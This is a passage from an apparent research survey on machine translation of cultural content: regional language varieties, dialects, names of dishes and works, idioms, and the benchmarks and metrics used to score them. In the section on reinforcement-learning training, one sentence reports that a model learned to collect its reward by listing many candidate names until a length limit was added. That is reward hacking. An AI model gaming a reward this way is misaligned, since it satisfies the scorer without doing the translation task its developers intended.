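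These two models also lower *Cultivar*'s average Δ. Over all 32 models and all locales, it is −0.49 BLEU. Without the two, it is +0.10, so for the other 30 models the local versions were no harder on average than the originals. Including Seed-X also makes the American advantage look larger. It scored 5.4 BLEU higher on Chinese sentences about the United States than on those about China, while the gap for the other nine models in the error count was between 0.2 and 1.9.

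Every dedicated translation model also lost a little, from 0.5 BLEU for the larger MADLAD model to 2.3 for the largest Hy-MT2, while most general LLMs gained slightly. The dedicated models' developers may have used FLORES to choose between versions of a model, or the dedicated models may have learned fewer names because they were trained on less ordinary text. *Cultivar*'s results don't distinguish between these explanations.

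### Writing for Brazil or Portugal

A text may be about one country but written for readers in another. A Brazilian reading about Lisbon expects a bus there to be called an *ônibus*, although people in Lisbon call it an *autocarro*. A system's ability to produce a translation that suits its readers is therefore separate from its knowledge of the place described.

Google researchers built the standard test of this. Riley, Dozat and colleagues (2022), in *FRMT*, had professionals translate sentences from English Wikipedia into Portuguese for Brazil and for Portugal, and into Mandarin for mainland China and for Taiwan. Some of the sentences come from articles about things with different names in the two regions, such as buses, or pineapples, which are *bōluó* on the mainland and *fènglí* in Taiwan. For these, the team measured lexical accuracy:

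lexical accuracy = right-region words / (right-region words + wrong-region words)

In April 2022, Google Translate scored exactly 50% in both Portuguese and Mandarin. It produced one version for both regions of each language, so a word that was right for Brazil, for example, was wrong for Portugal. PaLM 540B, Google's largest language model at the time, scored 93% in Portuguese and 84% in Mandarin after seeing ten examples. The human translators scored 99% and 94%.

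Google Translate's single version mostly suited the larger region. On the sentences with regional words, it scored 56.2 BLEU against the Brazilian references and 35.6 against the Portuguese ones, a gap of 20.6 points. The gap between the mainland and Taiwan was 17.8 points. These gaps are probably larger than the effect of region, because different people wrote the references for each region. The gap between Brazil and Portugal was even larger, at 22.3 points, on randomly chosen articles, which have far fewer regional words.

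Human ratings better show how much region matters to readers. Under MQM, raters deducted an average of 1.73 points from human translations meant for their own region and 3.55 from those meant for the other. Readers clearly notice the difference, but a professional translation for the wrong region was still much better than PaLM's Mandarin translations, which lost 8.8 points even with raters from the right region.

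Riley and colleagues also checked whether the places mentioned in a text affect which regional variety a system writes, for instance whether a mention of Lisbon makes it write European Portuguese for Brazilians. They found no significant effect on the ratings, but it did happen in isolated cases. One model used the European spelling *património* ("heritage") for Brazilian readers only when the English text mentioned Lisbon or Portugal.

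Google has since added a separate model for Portugal. Sousa, Almasian and colleagues (2025) compared it with the older model on the FRMT sentences in *Tradutor*. They also used a classifier to label text as European or Brazilian Portuguese, then divided the share of output labelled European by the share of the human references labelled European.

| System | BLEU | COMET | European share, relative to human references |
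|---|---|---|---|
| Google, older model | 43.2 | 87.4 | 0.45 |
| Google, model for Portugal | 47.8 | 87.9 | 0.96 |
| DeepL | 49.8 | 88.5 | 1.00 |

COMET scores barely reflect the change that matters most to a reader in Lisbon. Sousa and colleagues suspect that COMET favours Brazilian Portuguese, because most of the available Portuguese text is Brazilian. The last column doesn't measure quality either. One small model they trained scored 1.18 on it but only 24.7 BLEU, because its Portuguese was very European but it often repeated the same token.

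Region matters much less when translating into English than from it. When Sousa and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the European and Brazilian Portuguese versions of the FRMT sentences into English, 87% of the results were identical, even though the system did not yet distinguish between the two varieties.

Newer LLMs can usually write European Portuguese when asked. *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tested conversation rather than translation, using 74 dialogues written to contain no clues to the user's country. An LLM judge scored the replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European).

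| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but an independent classifier gave it 99.3 for European Portuguese, so its result was not just due to bias toward its own output. Most of the models default to Brazilian Portuguese, and the weaker ones drift back to it later in a conversation even after being told to use European Portuguese. For the better models, the remaining problem is largely that users may not know they have to ask for the European variety.

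The likely cause is how much of the training text comes from each country. *Tradutor* reports that Brazilians make up more than 70% of native Portuguese speakers. For Chinese, *Characterizing Bias* (2025) compared 110 terms that differ between the mainland and Taiwan, and found the mainland terms significantly more common in every collection of text in simplified characters, the script used on the mainland. Converting a translation into Taiwan's traditional characters therefore isn't enough, because the words may still be the mainland ones.

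### Understanding dialects

Many dialects lack the dictionaries and newspapers that regional standards such as Brazilian and European Portuguese have, and people who write these dialects spell words as they hear them. For *CODET*, Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos (2023) collected sentences in 891 varieties of twelve languages, mostly from surveys by linguists, and translated them into English with NLLB.

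Some of the languages had no English reference. For these, the system's translation of a sentence in the standard language served as the reference for the same sentence in dialect, on the reasoning that the same meaning should produce the same English. This measures consistency, so a dialect translation gets a perfect score if the system makes the same mistake in both versions.

Scores generally fell with distance from the standard language. In Italy, they were highest in and around Tuscany, whose dialect is the basis of standard Italian. Swiss German scored higher in the north, nearer Germany. Among Arabic dialects, Riyadh's had the highest COMET score, about 0.9, and the dialect of Sfax in Tunisia had the lowest, about 0.8. The Bengali dialect of Jessore, one of those on which the standard language is based, scored 0.84, and Barisal's scored 0.73. The gap between those two was 0.12 in the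 smallest NLLB model and still 0.11 in one more than five times as large.

Differences in content can't explain these gaps, because the compared sentences mean the same thing. Individual errors can be severe. A Central Kurdish sentence meaning "In the elevator, I feel dizzy" was translated as "I'm in a mosque" from the Erbil dialect and as "I'm in the middle of a roller coaster" from the Mahabad dialect. In NLLB's translation of the standard version, the speaker was also in a mosque.

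*Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (2026) proposes dividing the score on dialect by the score on the standard language for such comparisons. Like *Cultivar*'s difference score, this ratio can make a model that is bad at both look better than it is.

### Writing Arabic dialects

As with low-resource languages, LLMs understand dialects better than they write them. The most recent results are for Arabic. Arabs write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic but speak, and often text, in dialects that differ between countries and even cities. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested LLMs on MADAR, which contains much the same travel phrases in many dialects. The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU scores for translation from English when it was prompted for "Arabic" and when it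 was prompted for the specific variety.

| Variety | Prompt asks for Arabic | Prompt names the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| Modern Standard | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Naming the dialect in the prompt almost quadruples the score for Egyptian. GPT-4.1-mini could already write Egyptian, but it produced Standard Arabic when the prompt said only "Arabic". A test with only the vaguer prompt would have badly underestimated its ability. The Omani result is unusual, perhaps because the Omani references are close to Standard Arabic. MADAR dates from 2018, so some of it may be in the models' training data.

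Other models write standard Arabic even when the prompt names the dialect. A human evaluator rated 100 Egyptian translations from each of four models for accuracy and for how Egyptian they were. EuroLLM-9B scored 93.0 for accuracy and 36.4 for dialect, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 96.3 and 96.0. An Egyptian would understand EuroLLM's translations, but they would sound as formal as a news bulletin. COMET does not penalize this, since it scores standard Arabic higher even when the reference translation is in dialect.

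*Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) covers more realistic material. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote English conversations set in 13 Arab countries, on subjects from farming to health care, and people from each country translated them into their own dialect. They threw out about 3% of the sentences, including one that mistakenly placed the Umrah pilgrimage in Medina instead of Mecca.

The 24 LLMs the team tested translated better from dialect into English than the other way round. They did best on Egyptian and the dialects of Syria, Lebanon and Jordan, and worst on Mauritanian. Human raters generally gave them more than 3 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, but in some countries only about 2 for natural dialect. NLLB did much worse than the LLMs at writing dialect. On single turns of a conversation, it scored 17.2 spBLEU for Egyptian and 9.8 for Moroccan, compared with 28.8 and 18.6 for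 Cohere's Command A.

The models also tended to score higher on sentences that share more words with standard Arabic. The overlap was 23% for Saudi dialect and 10% for Moroccan. The models usually scored lower on sentences with French and English loanwords written in Latin letters, which are common in Morocco and Tunisia.

In *Alexandria*, the content changes with the dialect, so a low score for Mauritanian could come from the dialect or from references to Mauritanian life that the models don't know. MADAR has no Mauritanian, but it covers neighbouring dialects and uses much the same phrases for every country. When the dialect was named, GPT-4.1-mini's three lowest scores on MADAR were for Tunisian, Moroccan and Algerian, so the dialect itself is probably the larger problem.

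## Names, dishes, institutions and other items without a ready equivalent

When a text about one country is harder to translate than the same text about another, a few words usually cause most of the difficulty, such as the name of a district, a dish or a ministry. Named entities were the largest group of errors in *Cultivar*'s count. Researchers have also built test sets that score only these words.

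### How the translations go wrong

Google Translate, ChatGPT, NLLB and LLaMA2 all got Wiener schnitzel wrong when Yao and colleagues tried them. None used the name that Wikidata records. The table adds the versions by NLLB and by LLaMA2, a small open LLM that Meta released in 2023.

| Source of the translation | Chinese for "Wiener schnitzel" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | *Wéiyěnà zhá niúpái* | Viennese fried steak |
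| NLLB | *Wéiyěnà shīníqiè'ěr* | Viennese, then the sound of "schnitzel" |
| LLaMA2 | *niúròu chǎo ròukuài* | Stir-fried cubes of beef |
| Google Translate and ChatGPT | *Wéiyěnà zhá zhūpái* | Viennese fried pork chop |

A Chinese reader may not know what *shīníqiè'ěr* is, but can see that the word is foreign and look it up. The translation "pork chop" reads naturally, so the reader has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

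Spelling by sound can also produce the wrong name. Chinese readers know the general Chiang Kai-shek as *Jiǎng Jièshí*, but someone working from the English spelling may write *Cháng Kǎishēn*, which looks like the name of a different man. When a system copies a term unchanged, as GPT-3.5 did with "polenta concia", the Latin letters stand out in Chinese text. Copying is easy to miss in Spanish, where it is often the correct way to handle an English name.

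The usual mistake with institutions and titles is to translate them word by word. A Spanish *escuela pública*, for example, is a state school, whereas an English public school charges fees. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of *Il giovane Holden*, the Italian title of *The Catcher in the Rye*. A literal English translation of an Italian question about the plot would call the novel "The Young Holden", which is good English but not the novel's English title.

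All these mistakes come from applying patterns that usually hold. Chinese writers spell most foreign surnames by sound, Spanish writers copy most English names, and most phrases mean roughly what their words mean. Training data contains millions of examples of these patterns. For a model to learn that a particular name is an exception, the data has to include that name together with its translation, or at least in similar contexts in both languages. "London" appears that way thousands of times, while a regional dish or a minor novel may appear a few times or never. A few examples are often not enough to override the pattern. Plausible but false equivalents probably arise in much the same way. If "schnitzel" appears in the training data mainly near words like "breaded" and "fried", the model will treat a common fried dish as a probable translation.

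The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because few developers publish their training data. Yao and colleagues observed that LLMs invented translations for rarely mentioned items even with the better prompts.

### CAMT, a test set built from Wikipedia

Yao and colleagues called their collection CAMT, for "culturally-aware machine translation". When they first posted the study in 2023, there was no large test of this kind. They assembled the collection almost automatically from sentences that already existed in English and one other language. The French and Spanish sentences came from Wikipedia, and the Hindi, Tamil and Telugu ones from a public collection of translated text. The Chinese ones came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had translated with the site's own tool, which offers a machine translation for the editor to correct.

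A program then linked names in the English sentences to Wikipedia articles. The team kept a sentence if a linked article belonged to one of 18 categories they considered cultural, such as food, fashion or religion, and if Wikidata listed a country of origin for the item. This left 6,948 sentences with almost 7,000 different items.

The team's measure of how well the output matches an item's recorded names, CSI-Match, finds the stretch of the output that comes closest to one of them:

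CSI-Match = 100 × (1 − edits / length)

"Edits" is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn that stretch into the recorded name. "Length" is usually that of the longer of the two. For Wiener schnitzel, whose recorded name has six Chinese characters, Google Translate's version misleads the reader but scores higher than NLLB's. It differs from the recorded name in only one character, "pig" instead of "cow", so it scores 100 × (1 − 1/6), or 83. NLLB's version has only the three characters for "Vienna" right, so it scores 50.

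CSI-Match works better on average than this example suggests. A Chinese speaker judged the accuracy of items in 200 translations. CSI-Match had a correlation of 0.89 with those judgements, compared with 0.78 for COMET and 0.77 for a measure that accepts only exact matches. The table shows the results for translation out of English.

| English into | NLLB | Google Translate | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
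| French | 77.7 | 77.9 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Spanish | 78.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 76.9 |
| Chinese | 53.1 | 71.9 | 67.2 | 45.0 |
| Hindi | 73.9 | 77.2 | 72.2 | 60.6 |
| Tamil | 64.4 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 44.0 |
| Telugu | 80.6 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 52.0 |

The systems hardly differed in French and Spanish, probably because many names are the same as in English and a system can get them right by copying them. Google Translate was best in the other four languages, and NLLB also beat both LLMs in the three Indian languages. The LLMs date from 2023, and newer ones have overtaken NLLB in general translation.

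The higher Telugu score in the table does not show that the systems handle culture better in Telugu than in French, because each language has its own sentences and the Telugu score covers only the 66 items for which Wikidata had a Telugu name.

Google Translate, NLLB and GPT-3.5 all scored higher when translating into English. For Tamil, Google Translate scored 68.7 from English and 91.9 into English. The team searched for items in the English text, so every item had an English name, usually one common enough to have its own Wikipedia article.

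### Items from the reader's own country

Yao and colleagues compared how well systems translated items from countries that speak the source language, countries that speak the target language, and all other countries. In French and Spanish, most systems did best on items from target-language countries. In the other languages, the result depended on the system. Google Translate still did best on target-language items in all of them, GPT-3.5 did so in Chinese and Tamil, and LLaMA2 did so in Hindi and Tamil. NLLB translated items from English-speaking countries at least as well as those from target-language countries in all four non-European languages.

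Some of these comparisons rest on too few items to support much of a conclusion. Tamil had 118 items with a recorded name and Telugu had 66, before the team divided them into three groups. An item's origin is also confounded with its fame and type. If the American items are mostly films and the Indian ones mostly towns, a difference between the groups may have little to do with either country.

### Glossaries and explanations

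One way to handle a name that a system cannot translate is to supply the translation. Yao and colleagues first put a short glossary before each English sentence. For translation into Chinese, this raised LLaMA2's CSI-Match from 45.0 to 80.2, but it raised NLLB's only from 53.1 to 58.3 and lowered its BLEU score from 23.2 to 17.3. NLLB was trained to translate all the text it receives, so it presumably treated the glossary as more text to translate. Replacing the English name in the sentence with the Chinese one worked much better for NLLB, raising CSI-Match to 78.7 without lowering BLEU.

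A translation can contain the correct name and still be unusable. Adding a glossary raised LLaMA2's CSI-Match score for English-to-Tamil translation from 44.0 to 88.9, but its BLEU score was only 1.2. The translations had the right names but otherwise shared almost nothing with the references.

The team then tested four kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5, translating from English into Chinese. GPT-4o compared each result with the human reference and judged which made the item easier for a Chinese speaker to understand, or whether the two were tied.

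| Added to the prompt | CSI-Match | Wins against the human reference | Wins on items with no recorded Chinese name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.2 | 33.2% | 31.7% |
| Glossary | 84.0 | 35.6% | not possible |
| Explanation from Wikipedia | 67.1 | 35.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-3.5's own explanation | 67.7 | 36.7% | 36.5% |

The glossary raised the CSI-Match score by 18 points, but a model can get this gain by copying, because the glossary contains the names that CSI-Match searches for. The glossary added only 2.4 points on the other measure, which is whether readers would understand the item.

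Explanations seem to help most with items that have no recorded name, but the Chinese set has only about 64 of these. The rise from 31.7% to 41.3% therefore comes from about six items, and another set of dishes and festivals might have given a different result. The improvement from GPT-3.5's own explanations is about half as large, but the model received no new facts, so it still suggests that polenta was not an isolated case.

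LLaMA2, which has less knowledge to draw on, translated "breakfast burrito" into Chinese as something like "breakfast relaxing bag" when given no help. When prompted to explain the dish first, it produced "breakfast shell". With the glossary, it used the established Chinese name for a burrito.

### Titles that cannot be translated word for word

Many of CAMT's items are easy because a system can copy or spell out a name like "RKC Waalwijk", a Dutch football club. Conia, Lee and colleagues tried to exclude such names from XC-Translate, their test set for translation from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Thai and Turkish. They chose Wikidata items whose English name differs by at least half of its characters from the French, German, Italian and Spanish names, and from word-for-word English translations of those names. *The Catcher in the Rye*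 qualifies because its French title is *L'Attrape-cœurs* and its Italian title names the hero.

Each item appears in a simple English question of fewer than 25 words, so that the name is the only hard part. Native speakers translated the questions and listed the acceptable names. The score, M-ETA, is the share of items for which the output contains one of those names.

M-ETA gives no credit for a near miss. One question is about the World of Ice and Fire, the setting of a series of fantasy novels, which in Italian is the *mondo delle Cronache del ghiaccio e del fuoco* ("world of the Chronicles of ice and fire"). A system that leaves out the Chronicles and writes *mondo del ghiaccio e del fuoco* would score 67 on CSI-Match but zero on M-ETA. The scores on the two test sets are therefore not comparable. GPT-4's average of 25.3% on XC-Translate means that it failed on three quarters of a set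 chosen because the usual methods don't work, not on three quarters of all names.

About 58% of the items in XC-Translate are works such as paintings, books, films, television series and music, and only 5.5% are food. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a system knows the local titles of works, and a developer whose users translate menus can't learn much from it.

### Retrieving names from a knowledge graph

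Instead of hoping that a model has memorised every title, Conia, Lee and colleagues had it look them up. Their system, KG-MT, uses Wikidata as a knowledge graph, which is a database of things and the links between them. One part of the system, the retriever, turns the English sentence into a list of numbers, t, and does the same for each item's name and description, giving e. It then ranks the items by

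similarity = (e · t) / (|e| |t|)

This is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The descriptions matter because many things share a name. The team trained the retriever to tell them apart using sets of items with identical names, where only one item in each set fitted the sentence.

KG-MT takes the three best matches and adds their names in both languages to the sentence, for example "The Catcher in the Rye → Il giovane Holden". It also gives the translation model the lists of numbers that represent those items. The team fine-tuned the model to use both. The table gives M-ETA scores for KG-MT built on NLLB, and for NLLB fine-tuned on the same data without retrieval.

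| English into | GPT-4 | NLLB | KG-MT | Gain over NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 5.4 | 1.8 | 39.6 | 37.8 |
| Japanese | 22.9 | 8.4 | 42.2 | 33.8 |
| Arabic | 23.8 | 20.5 | 50.6 | 30.1 |
| Korean | 18.4 | 17.7 | 47.1 | 29.4 |
| Turkish | 36.4 | 25.4 | 49.7 | 24.3 |
| Italian | 34.7 | 26.4 | 47.5 | 21.1 |
| German | 27.8 | 19.6 | 36.5 | 16.9 |
| Spanish | 35.2 | 31.5 | 47.8 | 16.3 |
| French | 28.5 | 24.7 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
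| Chinese | 19.9 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| Average | 25.3 | 17.9 | 41.1 | 23.2 |

Retrieval removed much of the difference between languages. NLLB's scores ranged from 1.8 to 31.5 without retrieval, but when it was added, nine of the ten languages scored between 36.5 and 50.6, and Thai scored about as well as French. NLLB's errors on names in Thai and Japanese therefore came largely from lacking the correct translations, and less from the grammar or script of those languages.

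KG-MT still got most items wrong, although its retriever placed the correct item among its three best matches 92% of the time. When the researchers supplied the correct item themselves, the average M-ETA score rose by only 11.6%. In many cases the system was given the right name and did not use it.

### The SemEval competition of 2025

SemEval, a yearly series of language technology competitions, used XC-Translate for one of its 2025 tasks. *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes 53 systems from 25 teams. Some systems received the Wikidata ID of the item in each sentence, so they only had to look up the name and use it. The others had to work out which words formed a name and what it referred to. The table shows a few systems of each kind.

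| Team and system | Received the item's number | M-ETA | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pingan, Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 89.1 | 94.7 |
| RAGthoven, GPT-4o | Yes | 88.5 | 95.0 |
| SALT, full system | No | 77.1 | 91.8 |
| SALT, version without an LLM | No | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| RAGthoven, GPT-4o | No | 45.3 | 91.7 |
| HausaNLP, Gemini with a short prompt | No | 33.6 | 89.3 |
| silp_nlp, GPT-4o | No | 13.5 | 77.6 |

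RAGthoven's GPT-4o system translated almost twice as many names correctly when it was given the item to look up. The two GPT-4o systems without that information also had very different scores, so a single score for "GPT-4o" is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt and tools used.

COMET is barely sensitive to errors in names. SALT's full system and RAGthoven's unaided one are 0.1 points apart on COMET but 32 points apart on M-ETA. An evaluator who relied on COMET would consider the two equally good, although one of them gets most of the names wrong.

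On this task, a good lookup helped more than a large model. SALT's version without an LLM searches a database for every sequence of words in the sentence, then translates with a small version of NLLB, raising the probability of the tokens in any name it finds. It came second among the systems that were not given the item's number, behind SALT's full system.

Before a system can look up an item, it has to notice that the item needs looking up. Conia, Li and colleagues consider this the main bottleneck for systems that must find the item themselves. Kabir and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests that didn't involve translation. LLMs were fairly good at filling in a British or American item missing from an English sentence, but much worse at identifying which words in a complete sentence were specific to the culture.

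Even the best systems that received the item's number got about one item in nine wrong. Conia, Li and colleagues give two reasons. If the established name looks nothing like the English one, a model sometimes uses a literal translation instead. Models also fail to fit a name into the grammar of the sentence. The second problem may be partly due to the scoring. The German title of Salinger's novel is *Der Fänger im Roggen*, which can correctly become *des Fängers im Roggen* within a sentence. The annotators were supposed to list names in a form that suited their own translation, but a system may build its sentence differently and need another form.

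Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, tried to stop models from ignoring the supplied name. They gave GPT-4o each item's name and description, then had it check its own translation for the name and for overall quality, and revise it if necessary. The system scored 88.5, compared with 87.6 for a RAGthoven system that gave GPT-4o the Wikidata name but had no such check. The difference is small, and the prompts also differed in other ways. The check may help more in some languages than others, since the system ranked first in Thai and Turkish but eleventh in French and Chinese.

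The competition also suggests why KG-MT may have done poorly in Chinese. XC-Translate's Chinese names are in traditional characters, for readers in Taiwan. A system that writes the right title in simplified characters usually gets no credit, and films and books often have different titles in Taiwan and on the mainland. One team, DeerLu, improved its Chinese score by converting the characters. Some of the errors in Chinese may therefore come from writing for the wrong region.

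### Names that models know but do not use

*Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, April 2026) reports the most recent results on XC-Translate, for models with no access to a database. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 33.9%, and the open model Qwen3-235B averaged 31.1%. Like the models of 2024, they often copied a name or translated it literally. One model translated a song's title as if the song were a medical manual.

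The researchers suspected that models knew more names than they used. When they had a Qwen3 model translate the same sentence up to 128 times, the right name turned up far more often than in a single attempt. This suggests they were right, but with so many attempts, many of the correct names could have been lucky guesses.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-14B reason about each sentence before translating it, and rewarded each translation by a fixed rule. The model received 0.2 points for a translation in the right format and another point if it contained an accepted name. It received nothing if the translation was more than twice as long as the references. Without such limits, the model learned to collect the reward by listing many possible names. The table shows M-ETA scores for six of the ten languages.

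| English into | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42.7 | 34.9 | 44.7 |
| Turkish | 40.4 | 26.0 | 30.0 |
| Japanese | 37.3 | 18.8 | 27.6 |
| Korean | 30.2 | 17.7 | 31.3 |
| Chinese | 29.9 | 26.6 | 33.4 |
| Thai | 16.0 | 8.0 | 17.1 |
| Average of all ten | 33.9 | 23.7 | 31.9 |

None of the items in the roughly 7,300 training sentences appeared in the test, so the model must have become better at using names it already knew. The training also slightly improved translation of general WMT texts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences, in which the model imitates the human translations, left the average almost unchanged at 23.9%. GPT-3.5 translated dishes better when it explained them first, which also suggests that models don't always use what they know.

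The trained model still got two thirds of the items wrong, and reasoning cannot recover a title it never learned. Looking names up works much better. KG-MT, built in 2024 on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 41.1%, which is higher than GPT-5-mini's score, and SALT's version without an LLM reaches 71.7%. None of these tests included the strongest LLMs of late 2026. Those models have probably learned more titles than GPT-5-mini, and many chatbots can search the web, though a translation request may not trigger a search.

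XC-Translate also favours systems that look up names, because every item in it has a name in the target language on Wikidata. The same search would find nothing for milk toast in Chinese, or for most of CAMT's items in Telugu. The system would then have to describe the item or find a substitute, and M-ETA can't score descriptions or substitutes. Among these studies, only the one by Yao and colleagues measured how well systems translate such items, and the models it tested are now about three years old.

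## Idioms, proverbs, humour and literary allusion

When a system mistranslates a film title, it is usually missing a fact that a database can often supply. But a system can mistranslate an idiom even when it can translate every word in it. In the Chinese novel *To Live*, the narrator says his father thought he had been *bùkě jiùyào* since childhood. The phrase literally means that medicine can't save him, but Chinese speakers use it for anyone who is past hope.

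| Kind of translation | English version |
|---|---|
| Literal | Even as a child I was beyond the help of medicine, my father said. |
| By function | I was a lost cause from the start, my father said. |
| Machine output | "I was raised without medicine, my mother said." |

The machine output is one of the failures that Yuan and colleagues collected. The English is fluent, but a reader might conclude that the family couldn't afford a doctor, although the narrator is a rich landowner's son.

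### Common words with another meaning

To translate an idiom, a system first has to recognise it. A rare name looks unfamiliar, but idioms consist of common words, and their literal meaning often fits the sentence. A database also helps less with idioms than with names. *The Catcher in the Rye* has one title in Italian, while *bùkě jiùyào* could become "hopeless", "a lost cause" or "past praying for", depending on who is speaking, so scoring against a fixed list of answers would count some good translations as wrong. Idioms should be easier than names in one respect, because dictionaries explain them and they appear in far more texts than the title of a minor novel does.

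Puns depend on how words sound, so they rarely survive translation. A New York cheese shop's Valentine's Day email had the subject line "Will you brie mine?", a play on "be mine". In the tests for *Be My Cheese?*, models often translated this as the equivalent of "be my cheese", which loses the pun. A human translator would probably write a different pun, perhaps about a different cheese.

An allusion only works if the reader knows the story behind it. *From Words to Worlds* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "three cobblers". In the full proverb, three smelly cobblers together equal Zhuge Liang, a third-century strategist famous for his cunning. "Two heads are better than one" gives an English reader the same advice, but it drops Zhuge Liang, so it would be a poor choice in a novel whose hero later dresses up as him.

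### How much worse the scores are

Two recent studies compare idioms and proverbs with other kinds of cultural content in literature. For the first, CanMT, Yuan and colleagues took 1,470 sentences from classic novels, such as *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina* and *The Great Gatsby*, together with professional translations of them. The sentences cover 12 translation directions. GPT-5-nano, a small LLM, compared each machine translation with the professional one and scored it from 1 to 7 on five criteria:

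- contextual accuracy, which is low if a *pipa*, a Chinese lute, becomes a banjo
- cultural adaptation, or whether the target reader will understand the item and accept it
- functional equivalence, which favours "What do you want, a medal?" over "Do I have to give you an award?" for a sarcastic remark
- fidelity to the literal content
- naturalness

In the second study, *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation*, Wang and Di (2026) took 500 short passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel about the decline of a wealthy family, and had eight LLMs translate them into Japanese. Sixteen people, who weren't told which translation was which, scored the results and a published translation by Ito Sohei from 1 to 5.

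The table gives contextual accuracy for CanMT and overall quality for the Japanese translations.

| Kind of item | CanMT (out of 7) | Japanese, average of eight LLMs (out of 5) | Japanese, Ito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography and ecology | 5.03 | 3.82 | 4.33 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | part of social customs | part of social customs |
| Material culture | 4.64 | 3.87 | 4.39 |
| Religion | part of social customs | 3.64 | 4.23 |
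| Social customs | 4.58 | 3.40 | 4.23 |
| Idioms, proverbs and similar expressions | 4.39 | 3.47 | 4.17 |

Idioms and proverbs score low in both studies, but in the Japanese study Ito also scored lowest on them. The LLMs scored 0.40 points lower on these expressions than on material culture, and Ito scored 0.22 lower. By the earlier formula, the gap not explained by the difficulty of the texts is 0.18 points. For social customs it is 0.47 − 0.16, or 0.31 points, so this was the LLMs' worst category compared with a good human translator.

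Wang and Di attribute the low scores for social customs to etiquette and forms of address, which depend on how the characters are related. A passage of a line or two seldom shows who outranks whom. Ito could draw on the whole novel, so a lack of context may explain part of the models' disadvantage.

No model matched Ito overall. OpenAI's o4-mini came closest, scoring 3.89 to his 4.27. At WMT 2025, by contrast, the best systems outscored human translators in several languages. The models' scores on both test sets may be too high, because most of these novels are famous and the models have probably trained on published translations of them.

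### Eight phrases from five emails

*Be My Cheese?* tests machine translation of advertising, where jokes and idioms are common. Its researchers work for Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Appen could therefore benefit from the paper's conclusion that models need more culturally informed data, but the company has published the emails, translations and ratings so that others can check them.

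Seven LLMs translated five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language rated the results from 0 to 3. They rated each email as a whole and 25 phrases from across the emails, for a total of 13,125 phrase ratings. The averages below exclude phrases that a model kept in English, which happened most often with idioms.

| Kind of phrase | Number tested | Examples | Mean score |
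|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays | 4 | "Labor Day", "NYE2026" | 2.20 |
| Cultural concepts | 13 | "koozies", "birthday present" | 2.19 |
| Idioms | 4 | "icing on the cake", "cat's pajamas" | 1.65 |
| Puns | 4 | "scent-sational", "shore enough" | 1.45 |

Some of the gap comes from the choice of phrases. "NYE2026" is a discount code, which a translator should copy, and most languages have an ordinary way to say "birthday present". Koozies, foam sleeves that keep drinks cold, are a better test of cultural knowledge. The study counts "full throttle" and "swipe right" as cultural concepts, though both are figurative. It counts "Sugar, spice, and everything nice" as an idiom, but the phrase is an allusion to a nursery rhyme.

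With this many ratings, the averages for these particular phrases are fairly precise, but they are much weaker evidence about idioms and puns in general because the study used only four of each. The phrases also differed a lot in difficulty. In the study's statistical model, scores varied more between phrases (a standard deviation of 1.76) than between raters (0.70).

Stronger models scored higher on the emails as a whole. GPT-5 averaged 2.10, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.97 and Aya Expanse 8B averaged 1.09. Newer models have since overtaken all seven, and the two studies on novels didn't test the leading LLMs of late 2026 either.

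### Knowing an idiom without using it

Yuan and colleagues tested whether bad translations come from missing knowledge. For each cultural item, they used GPT-4o to write a multiple-choice question asking for the best translation in context, with one right answer and three that would mislead a reader. Seven open models answered the questions and translated the sentences.

Knowledge helped. When a model answered every question about a sentence correctly, its translation scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher for contextual accuracy. Even then, some translations were poor. One Chinese sentence says that women have "one *xīnyǎn*", literally one "heart-eye", meaning that nobody can change their minds. A model correctly chose "stubbornness" as the translation of *xīnyǎn*, then wrote "Women are all heart-eyed", which in English sounds as if they are in love.

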